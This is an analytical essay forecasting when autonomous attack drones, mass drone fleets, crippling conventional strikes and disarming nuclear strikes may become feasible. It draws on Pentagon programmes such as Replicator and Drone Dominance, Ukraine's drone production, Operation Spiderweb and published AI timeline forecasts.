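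Drones have already selected and hit targets on their own. The Pentagon has published yearly goals for buying small attack drones, though most of those still need pilots. There seems to be no published estimate of when a crippling conventional strike will become possible. One author estimates that the conditions for a disarming strike will exist in the mid-2030s, assuming military hardware becomes far cheaper.

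### A drone that attacks alone

Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radars autonomously since the 1990s, and a Swedish test drone picked out and hit a vehicle in January 2026. A forecast that puts the first autonomous attack in the future must therefore use a stricter definition. It is still unknown how often a cheap drone would hit the right target against an enemy with decoys and jammers, and nobody seems to have forecast when cheap drones will do so reliably.

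In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, later signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, which predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". The Swedish test came ten and a half years later, so the prediction has held up fairly well. But the letter's main example was an armed quadcopter that hunts people, and the public evidence for that is much weaker than for drones that attack vehicles. The letter also predicted that autonomous weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. Cheap attack drones have spread that widely, but most still have a pilot.

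### Autonomous drones in large numbers

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline in August 2025 it had probably delivered only hundreds. T.S. Allen, who ran the first part of the programme until early that summer, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also quotes a former official's count of "only hundreds", but that official may well be Allen, so the reports may not be independent.

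Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator as deputy defense secretary, and she and her former speechwriter recount it in *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). They say it was on track when they left office in January 2025, but that they don't know whether it met its deadline or, if it didn't, why. They do describe funding as a serious problem, because Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025.

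The military analyst Bill Greenwalt forecast Replicator's progress fairly accurately in October 2023, when he told a House hearing that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of keeping to a timetable like the program's, except in very limited circumstances.

The Drone Dominance Program followed in late 2025, with $1.1 billion to spend over two years on small one-way attack drones. It holds four competitions, called Gauntlets, after which the Pentagon orders from the best performers. The table compares early goals with later figures. The goals come from the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* and DefenseScoop (2026). The later figures come from the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* and Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet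 1 Winners* (2026).

| | Early goal | Later goal or result |
|---|---|---|
| Total by 2027 | More than 300,000 drones | More than 200,000 (goal in June 2026) |
| Price per drone by the last round | $2,300 | About $3,000 (goal in June 2026) |
| First order | 30,000, delivered within five months | 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered by 25 August 2026 |

The deliveries came to 60 per cent of the drones ordered and 45 per cent of the number promised. Drones from several manufacturers were still waiting for inspection. In June, a senior official said that the Pentagon had ordered 30,000 drones, but Breaking Defense found only 20,000 on the programme's own website.

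In September 2026 the Pentagon announced plans to buy about 60,000 more drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The program's third Gauntlet should start about six months after the second, and the fourth and last about six months after the third ends, in autumn 2027 at the earliest. If deliveries take as long as they did in the first round, many of the drones will arrive in 2028.

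The 200,000 drones would not necessarily all be autonomous weapons. The Pentagon calls them "artificial intelligence-enabled", which could just mean that they have terminal guidance. The Army still seems to rely heavily on pilots. In MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*, the officer in charge says that the Army is close to having enough drones for every squad but still has to qualify the squads' pilots. It would need pilots much less if the drones could find and attack targets alone.

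Other American programmes also sound more autonomous than they are. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), which reproduces a Pentagon announcement, lists about 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 24,000 systems for stopping drones. The Air Force has planned to buy up to 2,000 uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* says these jets would engage enemies on their own, but only after a pilot had authorised it.

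The Pentagon also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Congress still has to approve it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. The new command could speed up buying and training, but its opening date is weak evidence of what the drones will be able to do.

Ukraine is closer to mass use because it builds far more drones. Its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. If one in 200 had AI guidance, roughly as in 2024, that would be 22,500 drones, though pilots would still have chosen most of their targets. In late 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told Reuters he expected many more drones with automatic targeting in 2025, and the first real, small-scale use of swarms. Small groups of drones have since used Swarmer's software, which fits his prediction.

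China has set goals for its armed forces as a whole for 2027 and 2035, and it aims to have a "world-class" military by mid-century. Its plans call for AI throughout its forces, but these dates don't show when it will have large numbers of autonomous drones. Chinese commentary on American plans is also a poor guide to timing. Hicks and Sherman quote Chinese reactions that called Replicator "wishful thinking", yet a year after its launch, Chinese state television aired a half-hour special on it.

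### A strike that cripples a conventional force

Operation Spiderweb, the closest precedent, destroyed about a tenth of Russia's Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers with drones flown mostly by human pilots. The earlier estimate for an attack on 60 bombers was 420 small drones, and by August 2026 American manufacturers had delivered 32 times that number under one programme. The number of drones is no longer the main obstacle to an attack on bombers in the open.

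Range is still a limitation. In the second Gauntlet, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, while only 24 per cent of drones reached 10 kilometres in the first. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because one figure counts models and the other counts drones, and a model may have been counted after a single successful flight. An attacker would still have to bring such drones within a few kilometres of each base. At a March 2026 hearing, one member explained that a separate Pentagon group leads on larger attack drones (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Drone Dominance's totals are therefore a poor measure of progress towards a long-range strike.

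Coordination is another obstacle. The Congressional Research Service expects swarming to require further advances in AI, communications or both. An attacker wouldn't need swarming against parked bombers unless the defender moved them often.

The date therefore depends heavily on which air force is attacked. A small air force that parks its aircraft in the open near a hostile border could lose most of them in any year from now on. A large air force that has built shelters and spread out its aircraft might be safer in 2030 than it was in 2025, even though drones will have improved.

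### A disarming strike on a nuclear power

Pimpale writes that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The attacker would still have to build and launch its satellites and interceptors, and put underwater drones to sea, so a strike that needed all of them would come later.

His forecast requires only AI that can do most of the engineering and office work, not better robots. He notes that AI's abilities have grown at roughly the same rate across many fields, and that aerospace manufacturing ranks in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. But he accepts that AI is much less mature in other kinds of engineering than in software. If costs fell only two- or threefold, as the company accounts he uses suggest, the plan might remain unaffordable, and these capabilities would then arrive much later than the 2030s, or never.

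The 2018 RAND report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, examined a similar danger, drawing on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. It concluded that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040, partly by making missiles and submarines easier to track, and that the mere belief in such an ability could be dangerous. It also described ways better information could make a crisis safer.

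That study described possibilities, so it is hard to prove wrong. Eight years on, sensors and targeting software have improved as it predicted, and strategists now regularly discuss the fear of being tracked. No government has publicly shown that it can locate all of another's submarines at sea at once. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says there is still too little evidence to measure AI's effect on stability, because states have barely begun to use it in their nuclear forces. Both the 2040 horizon and Pimpale's date are therefore based on argument, with no record of similar cases to check them against.

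### Why forecasts about AI in general don't give military dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April 2026, with medians before or around 2030 for AI that can take over a leading company's programming. In June the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a strong record of prediction, reported that its experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was 80 per cent. Treating these medians as one person's forecast gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

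The two groups disagree less than their dates suggest, because one forecast covers a single occupation and the other covers nearly all office work. Neither date applies to drones. Small models on cheap chips can already recognise a parked bomber in good conditions, so a drone doesn't need AGI for that. Even AI that wrote perfect software would not reveal where a submarine was.

Automated coding could nonetheless speed up military projects. Suppose a new drone takes 24 months to field, with six months of programming, six of testing, eight of manufacturing and four of training. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the total falls by nearly a quarter, to 18.6 months. The saving would be proportionally greater for an update to drones already in service, which needs little manufacturing.

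### What happens after the software works

**Production** problems delayed the first Drone Dominance order. Only three of the 11 companies had delivered everything by late August. Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using many cheap Chinese components, and Western factories make too few motors, batteries, sensors and chips to replace them. More orders should encourage new factories, as the Pentagon intends, but AI can do little to relieve the shortage of parts.

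Testing takes longer when the safety standard is higher. Pilots flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models in the second Gauntlet, or about 81 per model. If a model completed all 81 without a dangerous error, its makers could be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below about 4 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 flights without such an error, and a major software update might mean starting the tests again. An army at war may accept less testing, which is one reason Ukraine can move faster.

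Soldiers also have to practise against jamming, which can interfere with civilian radio users and aircraft. The Army is working with the Federal Aviation Administration so soldiers can practise this at their home bases. Autonomous drones would need fewer pilots, but commanders would still have to learn in what conditions the software fails.

Gathering intelligence and preparing in secret can take the longest, judging by the 18 months Spiderweb took. Even after that preparation, an attacker needs to know on the morning of the strike which aircraft are at the base and whether the hangars are full.

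The defender can then undo much of this work, as Russia did in part by moving its bombers after Spiderweb. The Pentagon has sent Central Command about 18 counter-drone systems for every one-way attack drone. Forecasts based only on the attacker's technology will usually be too early.

### Signs that would change the dates

| Event | Would suggest an earlier date | Would suggest a later date |
|---|---|---|
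| Drones attack alone reliably | Independent hit and error rates from combat missions without pilots | Armies going back to piloted or cable-guided drones after attacks on the wrong targets |
| Large numbers of autonomous drones | On-time deliveries, and units that need far fewer pilots per drone | Another cut to the 200,000 goal, or continued shortages of parts |
| A crippling conventional strike | One operator directing dozens of armed drones through heavy jamming | New shelters, nets and routine dispersal at major air bases |
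| A disarming nuclear strike | Steep falls in the price of satellites and interceptors, or underwater drones that follow submarines for weeks | Stable hardware prices, more submarines on patrol, or a treaty limiting interceptors |

The third Gauntlet should begin around early spring 2027 and will show whether American factories have caught up. Pimpale says the United States will launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. That launch alone would mean little, because watching all the oceans would take many satellites.

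Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, is due on 28 January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. It may offer new forecasts, but one of its three leaders is Palmer Luckey, whose company, Anduril, sells drones to the Pentagon. Any forecast dates would therefore deserve more weight if test results supported them.

A navy that learned to follow its rival's submarines would probably keep that secret. Outsiders might notice only the rival's response, such as extra patrols, new silos or missiles on higher alert. But a government might also make those moves out of fear of a capability that nobody had yet built.
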